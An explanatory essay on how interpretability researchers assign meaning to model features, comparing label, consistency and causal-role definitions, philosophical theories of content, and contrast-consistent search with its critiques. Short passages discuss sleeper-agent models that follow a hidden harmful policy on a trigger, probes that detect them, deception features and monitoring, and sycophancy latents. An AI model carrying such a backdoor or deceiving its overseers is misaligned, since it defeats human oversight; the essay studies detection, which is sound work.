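# What a model feature means: definitions by consistent behavior, by human label and by causal role

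## What a feature is, and three ways to say what it means

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as the next word, through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers used in these steps; developers design the training procedure but don't write the steps by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies these steps. Its researchers hope to explain how a network reaches its outputs and to catch problems that the outputs alone would not reveal. They look inside the network for units or directions they can name, such as "truth", "desperation" or "toxic persona", and call these features. Naming a feature makes a claim about what it means, and researchers support such claims with different kinds of evidence.

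### Activations, directions and the tools for studying them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the activation. Researchers treat this list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number.

The obvious thing to name is a neuron, a single entry in the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an ideal case. A neuron has a large value wherever the text contains the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and moves the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher turns it up or down. Real neurons often respond to several concepts with no visible connection. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes more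 features than it has dimensions, each along its own direction in activation space, with the directions nearly at right angles to each other. This remains a hypothesis for large models, since neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

A direction is a vector in activation space, and a feature's strength is how far an activation points along it. For an activation h and a direction v of length 1, the strength is the dot product v · h, which is found by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. In a network with only two dimensions, if h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Not every concept corresponds to a direction, and Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

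The same arithmetic covers the two most common interventions, steering and ablation. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. Adding 2v to h gives (4.2, 2.6), and the strength rises to 4.6. Ablation removes the feature's contribution. Subtracting 2.6v from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has zero strength along v. In both cases the researcher then runs the remaining layers and observes how the output changes. An interchange intervention instead replaces activations with those from another input. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a model completing "the capital of France is". A researcher swaps in activations from "the capital of Italy is" and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. The swap can locate information that differs between the two prompts, but not information they share,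 such as the fact that the answer is a city.

All of this requires a direction, and one way to find one is to train a probe for a chosen concept. A researcher collects examples, labels each one, records the model's activations on them, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier is linear, its weights are a direction. A simpler method subtracts the average activation over the negative examples from the average over the positive ones.

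MacDiarmid and colleagues used the simpler recipe in 2024 on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input (here, the year 2024 instead of 2023) and then follows a hidden, harmful policy. They computed a direction from pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. None of the dialogues had to contain the trigger. Barez and colleagues report that strength along that direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50% is no better than chance and a value near zero means the score ranks them backwards. The result is impressive as detection, but it is weaker evidence that the direction means "danger", because the experimenters' own explanation is that the two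 groups of inputs lie far apart, so many directions would separate them.

A flexible enough probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the activations, so careful researchers also train a probe on random labels and report how much worse that one does. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that later layers use it.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary:

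h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here the d's are the dictionary's directions, usually of length 1, and most of the z's are zero for any given input. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …), a penalty that pushes the z's towards zero. λ sets how much weight sparsity gets. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used the method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind most language models. By mid-2024 researchers were applying it to models with billions of parameters. The reconstructions lose some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions, and the model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

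Many researchers call a dictionary entry a latent, because "feature" already has too many uses. A latent comes out of training without a name. To name it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the latent most (its top-activating examples), and ask a person or another language model what the passages have in common. The answer can depend on which text they use. In one study that Sharkey and colleagues cite, annotators gave the same directions in BERT, an older language model, very different meanings when the examples came from different data sets.

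Top-activating examples also cover only the input side of a feature, which is what makes it active, and leave out the output side, which is what its activity changes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and that promotes the concept of war in the output. A reader would need both facts to find the feature's likely meaning, which is talk of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

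### Three definitions

Let u(x) be the activity of a feature on an input x. This activity can be the strength along a direction, the value of a latent, or the score of a probe. We can say what u means in at least three ways.

On the **label-based definition**, a feature means the human concept whose labels its activity matches. Annotators mark each input with c(x) = 1 if the concept is present and c(x) = 0 if it is absent, and the feature means c if its activity u(x) is close to c(x) across the labelled data. Accuracy and AUROC measure how close. The definition is easy to apply and produces names that people understand. However, it cannot discover new concepts, because somebody has to think of a concept first and define it well enough to label examples.

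On the **consistency-based definition**, a feature means whatever its activity consistently tracks across inputs, rewordings and logical relations. If x′ rewords x without changing what it says, then u(x′) should equal u(x). If u is meant to be the probability that a statement is true, then u(x) + u(not x) = 1, because exactly one of x and its negation is true. Human labels don't fix the feature's meaning, but someone still has to decide which rewordings preserve a statement's meaning and which constraints apply.

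On the **causal-role definition**, a feature means what it contributes to the model's later computation and output. The test is to hold u at a chosen value m, leave the rest of the computation intact, and compare the resulting output with the ordinary one:

effect of u on x = y(x, do(u := m)) − y(x)

Here y is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a particular word. The "do", a notation from the statistics of cause and effect, means that an experimenter set the value rather than just observing it.

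What a researcher can conclude depends on whether they observed u or set it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. If setting those activations to a chosen value produces refusals, then intervening there changes refusal on the prompts tested. This still doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold on new prompts. The caution seems warranted, because Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.

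The names of the three definitions are descriptive and don't refer to rival schools. A single paper may rely on more than one definition. For the "blue" neuron, the choice of definition would hardly matter, because its labels, consistency and effects all support the same meaning. An invented example shows what happens when they support different meanings.

Suppose a company's AI assistant answers 100 customer messages, 40 angry and 60 calm. An exclamation mark appears in 38 of the angry messages and 4 of the calm ones. One unit inside the model fires on exactly those 42 messages.

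An annotator compares the unit's firing with the label "angry" on 100 messages. The two agree on 94 of them, since the unit fires on 38 angry messages and does not fire on 56 calm ones. The unit's AUROC is also about 0.94, if ties count as half. Under the label-based definition, the unit means "anger".

A colleague then rewords the messages. The unit stops firing when "Where is my refund!" becomes "Where is my refund.", though the customer is no less angry. It fires when "Thanks, that worked." becomes "Thanks, that worked!" The unit's activity follows the punctuation in every rewording, so on the consistency-based definition the unit means "exclamation mark".

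Finally, an engineer ablates the unit and reads the assistant's replies. They still include apologies and offers of a refund. The only change is that full stops have replaced the exclamation marks. On the causal-role definition, the unit means "reply with an exclamation mark".

All three results are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. If the company only wants to sort its mail, it can use the unit as an anger detector and accept six errors in a hundred, though the error rate may rise if customers change their punctuation. If the engineer wants to stop the assistant from reacting to anger, ablating the unit won't help.

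A wrong guess about what a unit means matters more when the unit is labelled "deception". Sharkey and colleagues warn that it may be hard to tell features that recognise deceptive behaviour from mechanisms that cause it. They think monitoring could still be useful, because an alarm that goes off for both would help to catch the mechanisms. The problem would be more serious for anyone who planned to remove the deception by deleting the feature.

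### What researchers call a feature

The word "feature" is also used in different ways. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that it sometimes refers to a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Joshi and colleagues find that those who mean a part of the model use the word for neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that carries out some task).

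These usages reflect different ideas of what a feature is for. In the most ambitious sense, a feature is a computational primitive, meaning one of the basic variables in the algorithm that the network runs. Finding features is then like decompiling software, where an engineer recovers a program's variables from machine code. The most convincing successes come from small networks with simple tasks, such as a transformer that does modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms. It is an open question whether a large language model has a single clean algorithm of this kind. Some primitives would also lack a convenient human name. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) gives the example of a loop counter, which is essential to a program but doesn't represent anything in its input or output.

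In everyday use, "feature" more often means a property of the input that the model represents and that researchers can manipulate to change the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues adopt a similar definition, in which a feature is a geometric structure in activation space whose activity both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Their definition therefore includes both a label and a causal role. Others use "feature" simply for a dictionary element. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) does this and treats the relation between such elements and human concepts as a question to investigate. This seems safer, because that relation should be established by experiment rather than assumed in the definition.

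The number of features a network has depends on which sense of "feature" we choose. Suppose researchers use twenty pictures to study a vision model that sorts objects into red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes. One layer represents the object's colour and shape, and the next layer uses both to choose a word. Two features, colour and shape, describe this algorithm. But the researchers could also count four features, one for each kind of object, and check that the model treats all objects of the same kind alike. They could even count twenty, one per picture, and record what the model does with each. All three descriptions fit the model's behaviour on these twenty pictures.

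A sparse autoencoder may not learn the two features that the model computes with. Suppose colour is on one axis and shape on the other, so that a red cube sits at (1, 1) and a blue egg at (−1, −1). A dictionary of properties reconstructs the red cube from two entries of size 1, so the sparsity penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A dictionary with an entry for red cubes uses one entry of size √2, or about 1.4. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the dictionary of objects because its penalty is lower. Smith describes the same danger for three colours and three shapes, where a dictionary that is too large may hold the nine combinations instead of the six properties. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every data point.

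*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, a 2026 paper, therefore concludes that such features are underdetermined, meaning that they are not a unique decomposition of the model's activity. Williams and colleagues are less troubled by this. They note that nobody in biology expects a single correct level of description, and that an organ and a cell can both be the right thing to study.

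That tolerance has limits, because the descriptions do not all support the same predictions. We can't use the list of twenty pictures to predict how the model will treat a twenty-first. The list of four objects covers any new picture of a red cube, which is enough for a tester who wants to check the model one kind of object at a time. But only the description by colour and shape explains why a single edit, reversing the colour coordinate, should make the model call red cubes blue cubes and red eggs blue eggs.

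## What philosophy says about the meaning of an internal state

As with a network feature, several descriptions of what a nerve cell responds to can fit every observation so far, and philosophers of mind have long asked what would make one of them the correct account of the cell's meaning. In their terms, an internal state's content is what the state is about, and a state with content is a representation. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds two principles behind most of their theories. Under an information principle, content depends on what causes the state, which is the input side of a feature. Under a use principle, content depends on what the state causes, which is the output side. Few philosophers expect either principle to be enough on its own. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such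 as democracy, and the use principle often leaves several meanings possible.

### The frog and the fly

Certain cells in a frog's visual system fire when something small, dark and moving comes into view, and their firing makes the frog snap at it. In the frog's pond such things are nearly always flies, so observers call the cells a fly detector. Suppose an observer records 200 moments. In 95 of them a fly passes, in 5 a speck of leaf drifts by, and in the other 100 nothing small and dark moves. The cells fire for every fly and every speck of leaf, and at no other time.

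The label "fly" is right 195 times out of 200, so the label-based definition gives the meaning "fly". The cells also fire when an experimenter replaces the fly with a pellet or a dark disc on a thread, so the consistency-based definition gives "small dark moving thing". The causal-role definition gives something like "snap here". "Food here" would also fit, because snapping only helps the frog if it catches food.

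A representation should be able to misrepresent, which means presenting the world as it isn't. Under the label "fly", the cells made five errors, but the observer chose that label, and the errors vanish if she relabels her data "small dark moving thing". Errors are even harder to define on a pure consistency account, which identifies the meaning with whatever the activity reliably tracks. The activity tracks specks of leaf as reliably as flies, so anything we might call a false alarm becomes part of the meaning, which grows into "fly, or speck of leaf, or pellet". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or", and Jerry Fodor made it a central objection to theories that rely on correlation alone.

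Logical constraints help a little because they can reveal that two states are inconsistent with each other. If a feature gives "Paris is in France" a score of 0.8 and "Paris is not in France" a score of 0.7, the scores add up to 1.5, so at least one must be wrong. But scores of 0.1 and 0.9 would pass this check, because they add up to 1, even though both are badly wrong.

### What information leaves out, and what function adds

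Fred Dretske based his theory of content on information. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that, on his 1981 definition, a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p given the state is 1 under the right background conditions. The invented mail-sorting unit fires on 42 messages, all of which contain an exclamation mark and 38 of which are angry. It therefore carries the information that the message contains an exclamation mark, but not that a customer is angry, because 38/42 is only about 0.90.

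Other philosophers let information come in degrees. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, which for a state R and a property z is

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Here H(z) is our uncertainty about z, measured in bits, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains after we observe R. The mail-sorting unit carries 0.97 − 0.32 = 0.65 bits of information about anger and 0.98 − 0 = 0.98 bits about exclamation marks. Because the unit carries a good deal of information about both, and nearly everything correlates with something, information alone can't determine what a state means.

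This theory underlies probing, so it loosely supports the label-based definition. But Dretske's standard is much stricter than a high AUROC, and the theory doesn't favour correlations that have a human name. The theory supports the consistency-based definition about as well.

Dretske's strict notion also rules out false information, so he needed another way to explain error. On his account, a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of a learning period, and it misrepresents if it later occurs without that thing. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that a system can acquire this representational function during learning only if it already has the right causal organisation, and that organisation is part of what the theory should explain.

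Fodor's solution was to rank the causes. Zebras make a person think "zebra", and so do cleverly painted mules. But the mules have this effect only because zebras do, whereas zebras would still have it if the person learned to spot the paint. The thought therefore means "zebra", and thinking it about a mule is an error. For the frog, this test seems to favor "small dark moving thing", because flies and specks of leaf both set off the cells by being small, dark and moving. The theory is closest to the consistency-based definition but differs from it, because Fodor's ranking depends on what would happen if one of the causal links broke, and a record of when the feature is active doesn't show that.

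Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory explains a state's content by its history. In this approach, called teleosemantics, content depends on function, and on the standard view a state's function is whatever explains why natural selection favoured it. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, applies this view to the frog. If the cells helped ancestral frogs to multiply by carrying information about flies, then the cells in today's frogs represent flies, and they misrepresent when they fire at a speck of leaf. Karen Neander reads the similar case of the toad differently. Selection favoured toads with cells that fired reliably at small, dark, moving objects, because those toads caught more flies, so she concludes that the cells represent small, dark, moving objects. On her reading, firing at the speck of leaf is not an error, and the cells would be wrong only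 if they fired when no such object was there.

A theory of function allows for error, but its supporters can agree on a state's history and still disagree about which of its firings are errors. The theory's clearest advantage is that a state can keep a function it seldom fulfils. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that prey often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed predator. If nine alarms in ten are false, the alarm matches the label "predator" badly and tracks something more like rustling in the grass, but its function is still to warn of predators. None of the three definitions captures this, because none includes the state's history.

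### Role, charity and a mixed theory

On a functional-role (or conceptual-role) theory, a state gets its meaning from its place in a larger system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a circuit that receives two shapes and two faces. One middle part outputs 1 if the shapes match, another outputs 1 if the faces match, and the last part outputs "yes" if the two middle parts have the same output. The part that compares the faces means "these faces match" because of its inputs and its effect on the last part. Given two diamonds and two smiling faces, both middle parts output 1 and the circuit outputs "yes". If an experimenter then sets the face-comparing part to 0, that part misrepresents the faces, and the circuit wrongly outputs "no".

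Suppose a trained network behaves like this circuit except that it treats one particular pair of unlike faces as a match. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents that pair. But a second circuit, whose middle part means "these faces match, or they are that odd pair", would fit the network perfectly, and under that description the network makes no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, now on the output side. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation is possible here only if we can have reason to prefer a description that fits less well. For instance, the simpler circuit might predict more, or the wider system might tend to correct the odd answer as an error.

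The causal-role definition is closest to the philosophical idea of functional role. A functional role normally includes a state's causes and its links to other states, while the causal-role definition counts only the state's later effects.

In the 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter who knows nothing of a stranger's beliefs, desires or language could work them all out together. Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only the stranger's behaviour, while Lewis allowed all the physical facts. Chalmers sees interpretability research as a computational version of Lewis's project. Both Davidson and Lewis relied on a principle of charity. Davidson's interpreter assumes that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and largely coherent, while Lewis's interpreter expects the stranger to make the errors that we would have made with the same evidence and training.

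The principle of charity gives some support to the consistency-based definition, since states that constantly contradicted one another wouldn't count as beliefs. It also gives some support to the label-based definition, since the interpreter judges truth by her own standards. But charity applies to a whole system of beliefs, while interpretability researchers usually ask about one direction at a time.

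In Nicholas Shea's theory, which combines information with use, a state represents something when the system exploits a relation between the state and that thing. The relation may be a correlation, like that between smoke and fire, or a correspondence of structure, like that between a map and a city. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder however people arrange the obstacles. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is, one explanation covers every route, whereas an account in terms of nerves and muscles would need a different explanation for each. Shea's theory supports the label-based and causal-role definitions together, provided that the same information figures in both.

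### Harding's criteria and the case against the third

Jacqueline Harding turned these ideas into conditions that an interpretability researcher can test. As Geiger and colleagues summarise them, a state represents a property in a given task if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
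- **Misrepresentation:** the state could misrepresent the property.

The mail-sorting unit meets the information criterion for anger. It fails the use criterion, because ablating it changed only the punctuation of the replies.

Yetman keeps the requirement that a state carry information about a property, and defines use more fully. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the property, and the state must be part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink for a driver whose behaviour has nothing to do with ink.

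Yetman drops the misrepresentation criterion. Harding, like Shea, wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman thinks neither can do this alone, because whether a representation leads to success depends on the procedure that uses it. A driver who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably fail, while a driver whose map is accurate only for the highways will do well as long as she stays on them. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false, so not every representation has to be capable of error.

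This is a good argument against using error to explain failure, but error was also supposed to help determine which of several things a state represents, and the argument doesn't address that. The frog's cells carry information about flies and about small dark moving things. The frog exploits both kinds of information, and the cells play the same part in the mechanism either way. Yetman's conditions therefore seem to imply that the cells represent both, and we need some standard of error to choose between them. Chalmers suggests a middle position, in which a good theory of content must allow for error, but the possibility of error doesn't help determine content.

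### When a feature counts as a belief

A feature that researchers call "truth" raises the more specific question of whether it records what the model believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees, and the better a feature meets them, the more useful it is to treat the feature as a belief.

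The label-based requirement is accuracy, which means that what a researcher decodes from the feature should mostly be true on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. The reason is close to Davidson's. If beliefs are to help explain why a model performs well, many of them should be true. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, which would be closer to Lewis, but it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on much of the internet.

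Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because researchers can only measure it on settled questions, not on claims like "humans have free will". On settled questions, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe, and a probe could have learned any of these instead. This is a practical worry, since Levinstein and Herrmann found that some accurate probes failed once the sentences contained negations.

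Coherence is the requirement based on consistency. The feature should follow the rules of logic and probability, treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, and extend to combinations of sentences. A researcher can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

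Coherence isn't enough either. A feature that tracked what is true in some other possible world, such as one where Paris is in Spain, would pass every test of coherence, because truth in that world obeys every law of logic. Adding accuracy excludes that world, but not one that matches ours on every sentence in the test set and differs elsewhere. We most want to know what the model believes about sentences outside the test set.

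Use is the causal-role requirement. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the feature as a belief. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, where changing a noun from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are". The effects of a belief are harder to predict because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would use them differently.

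Uniformity requires that one method of reading the feature work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. None of the three definitions has a matching requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity on practical grounds, because researchers who must find the feature again in each subject can't use it to learn what a model believes about a new one. They report some weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the truth direction for positive statements about cities can differ from the direction for negative ones.

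### One meaning, or one meaning for a purpose

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders hope for monosemantic units, which have one meaning each. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, lists five criteria that they use to decide whether a unit qualifies:

- It fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
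- A short description covers its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The paper counts only two conditions as part of monosemanticity itself. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria provide inconclusive evidence or describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand.

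This strongly supports the causal-role definition. On this view, a match with a human label or a tidy set of inputs is at most a reason to suspect that a unit has one meaning. But the second condition depends on a level of detail that somebody has to choose. For example, a unit might be active on insults in both English and French. Splitting it by language doesn't help a researcher predict rude replies, so for that purpose the unit has one meaning, but the split may matter a great deal to someone studying translation.

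Williams and colleagues would regard this as normal because they don't expect a single correct level of description. They would judge each way of dividing up the network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. The philosopher Frances Egan goes further. As Wu describes her view, physical states have no content of their own, and theorists add it as an interpretation.

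The two positions differ less than they seem to. A researcher's purpose can determine whether she counts insults in two languages as one thing, but it doesn't affect whether ablating the unit makes replies less rude. Once she has chosen the question and the level of detail, experiments can show that her answer is wrong. Egan's view is harder to reconcile with the search for hidden goals, because researchers who search for them assume there is something to find before anyone interprets it.

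### Do language models have the right history?

If meaning depends on function, and function on history, then a language model's features need a suitable history to have meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein think training provides one, because it keeps weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an organism reproduce. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and training updates aren't, since both processes supply a standard of success.

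This standard may be the wrong one, however, because a model that learns to predict the next word succeeds or fails by matching text, whatever the facts are. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that many models undergo further training in which people rank their answers, partly for truthfulness. Success then depends on how the world is, so the model acquires the function of producing true statements and misrepresents when it produces a false one. Their argument implies that a chatbot trained only on text can have states about the world, while CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, probably doesn't, because nothing in its training rewards getting the world right.

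*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, another ICML 2026 paper, rejects the inference that human ratings make a model's features represent the world. On its account, features after the initial training represent statistics about which words occur together, and later training redirects them towards human beliefs. The disagreement matters most where the raters are mistaken. Suppose they all believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and reward the model for saying so. The model's "truth" feature then misrepresents the Great Wall if the model's function is to state truths, but works correctly if its function is to match what people believe. The frog example has the same ambiguity, since the frog's internal state could represent a fly or any small dark moving thing.

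*Doing without etiological functions* avoids the question by basing functions on people's purposes instead of training history. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, and any component that helps it do so by carrying information about the world has the function of carrying that information, even if the engineers don't know the component exists. Similarly, the Romans made concrete that lasted in seawater without knowing about the minerals that strengthened it, but those minerals still had the function of strengthening the concrete.

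Defining a component's function by what it contributes to people's purposes for the model suits a researcher who wants to know why a product fails at its job. It is less suitable for finding goals that nobody intended, because a component gets no function or content from serving such a goal. The training-history view has an advantage here, because training can reward a strategy that the developers never wanted.

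### From concepts to goals

Finding a concept in a model doesn't show what the model does with it, which is a further problem for anyone looking for the model's goals. Chalmers separates concepts, such as "war", from propositions, such as "a war has begun", and both from attitudes, such as believing that a war has begun or wanting that to be true. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a belief, a goal or a supposition made for the sake of argument. For example, a model that believes banks often deny loans to some group is very different from one whose goal is for banks to deny them.

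Current methods mostly find concepts. Chalmers credits Jiahai Feng and colleagues with a partial advance, a set of probes that detect a name, a country and whether the two are linked, as in "Greg lives in Italy". But a probe needs correct labels, which are much harder to get for a model's goals than for a small invented world. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but published work had not clearly shown that their latents encode goals. For example, the latent that researchers call "sycophancy" is active when a model flatters its user, which might mean that the model has the concept of flattery, that it aims to flatter, or only that it is flattering someone.

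Chalmers would like a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will win with probability 0.8, and then the goal of making that move. He doesn't think this requires us to decide whether the program has a mind. Even a thermostat has a goal in the modest sense he needs, and it shows why identifying a goal requires testing how the system uses the internal state.

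Suppose a thermostat stores two numbers, a room temperature of 65 degrees and a target of 70, and the heater is on. If we change the stored room temperature to 80, the heater switches off. If we change the target to 80 instead, the heater keeps running until the room reaches 80. The number 80 describes the room in the first case and sets a goal in the second because the two stored numbers affect the heater differently.

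## Contrast-consistent search, which defines truth by consistency

Most truth probes are trained on human labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth direction without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction whose scores satisfy a rule of logic, so it applies the consistency-based definition almost directly.

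Contrast-consistent search avoids labels because people can't reliably label what they don't know. If a model could tell whether a very long program has a security flaw and no reviewer could, nobody would be able to label the examples for a probe, although these are the answers we would most want from the model. Labels also contain people's mistakes. A model that learns by imitating human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns from human ratings may produce falsehoods that the raters don't notice. A probe fitted to the same people's labels could pick up the same errors.

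Burns and colleagues thought a model might still represent truth internally, because truth is useful for many tasks. They also thought logic could help find it, because they expected few other features to satisfy the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add to 1.

### How the method works

The researcher collects yes-or-no questions and answers each one both ways. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair. One of the two is true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each.

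The two activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and partly because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researcher normalizes the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". Suppose that along some direction the "Yes" texts average 6 and the "No" texts average 2. A pair with strengths of 7 and 1 becomes +1 and −1, while a pair with strengths of 5 and 3 becomes −1 and +1. The difference that remains within each pair may reflect truth.

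A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1. Call its output p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two losses as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything has a consistency loss of (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0, but its confidence loss is 0.5² = 0.25, so its total is five times as high. The confidence loss alone would not be enough either, because it is 0 for a probe that gives 0 to both texts. The consistency loss for that probe is (0 − 1)² = 1.

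To answer a question, the researcher averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which is above 0.5 and means "yes" if high scores mean "true". The losses don't determine whether they do, because a probe with the two outputs swapped (p⁺ = 0.2 and p⁻ = 0.9) has the same total loss of 0.05 and gives the opposite answer.

Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one, so their evaluation used labels for this one choice. They also describe a way to choose without labels. If statements A and B fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false. The group that contains "A and B" is therefore the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate combined sentences.

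### The original results

The 2022 tests covered six language models, all far weaker than current ones, and ten data sets that ranged from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model that had been trained on most of the test data. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, averaged 67.2%, and a probe fitted to the correct labels reached 83.7%. A CCS direction found on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% when Burns and colleagues applied it to other data sets, so it wasn't specific to those reviews.

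Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models with a string of absurd answers, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations seemed to hold the right answer when the output didn't. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, though, so the model may have done worse because the prompt was unusual, not because it was imitating false text. The researchers did not test models that lie deliberately.

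### Other properties with the same loss

CCS found something that matched the right answers fairly often. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) dispute that the consistency rule explains why. They prove that every yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the rule perfectly.

Take the property of having an even number of letters. Let h = 1 if the question has it and h = 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe give p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is also 0, because one of the two outputs is always 0. "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats lizards?" both have 14 letters, so this probe gives "yes" for both, with no loss at all. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that any probe, perfect or not, has counterparts that give any chosen pattern of answers with exactly the same loss. (The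 second proof uses a corrected confidence loss that treats scores near 0 and near 1 alike.)

The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. CCS normally uses a linear probe, which can't track the number of letters in a question if the model has no direction for it, and it may not have one. The property the probe tracks depends on the prompt, the training procedure and what is prominent in the activations. Truth might be the most prominent property, but the losses give no reason to expect that.

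Farquhar and colleagues therefore added other properties to the text. In one experiment, they used film reviews as input to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with contrast pairs that labelled each review positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

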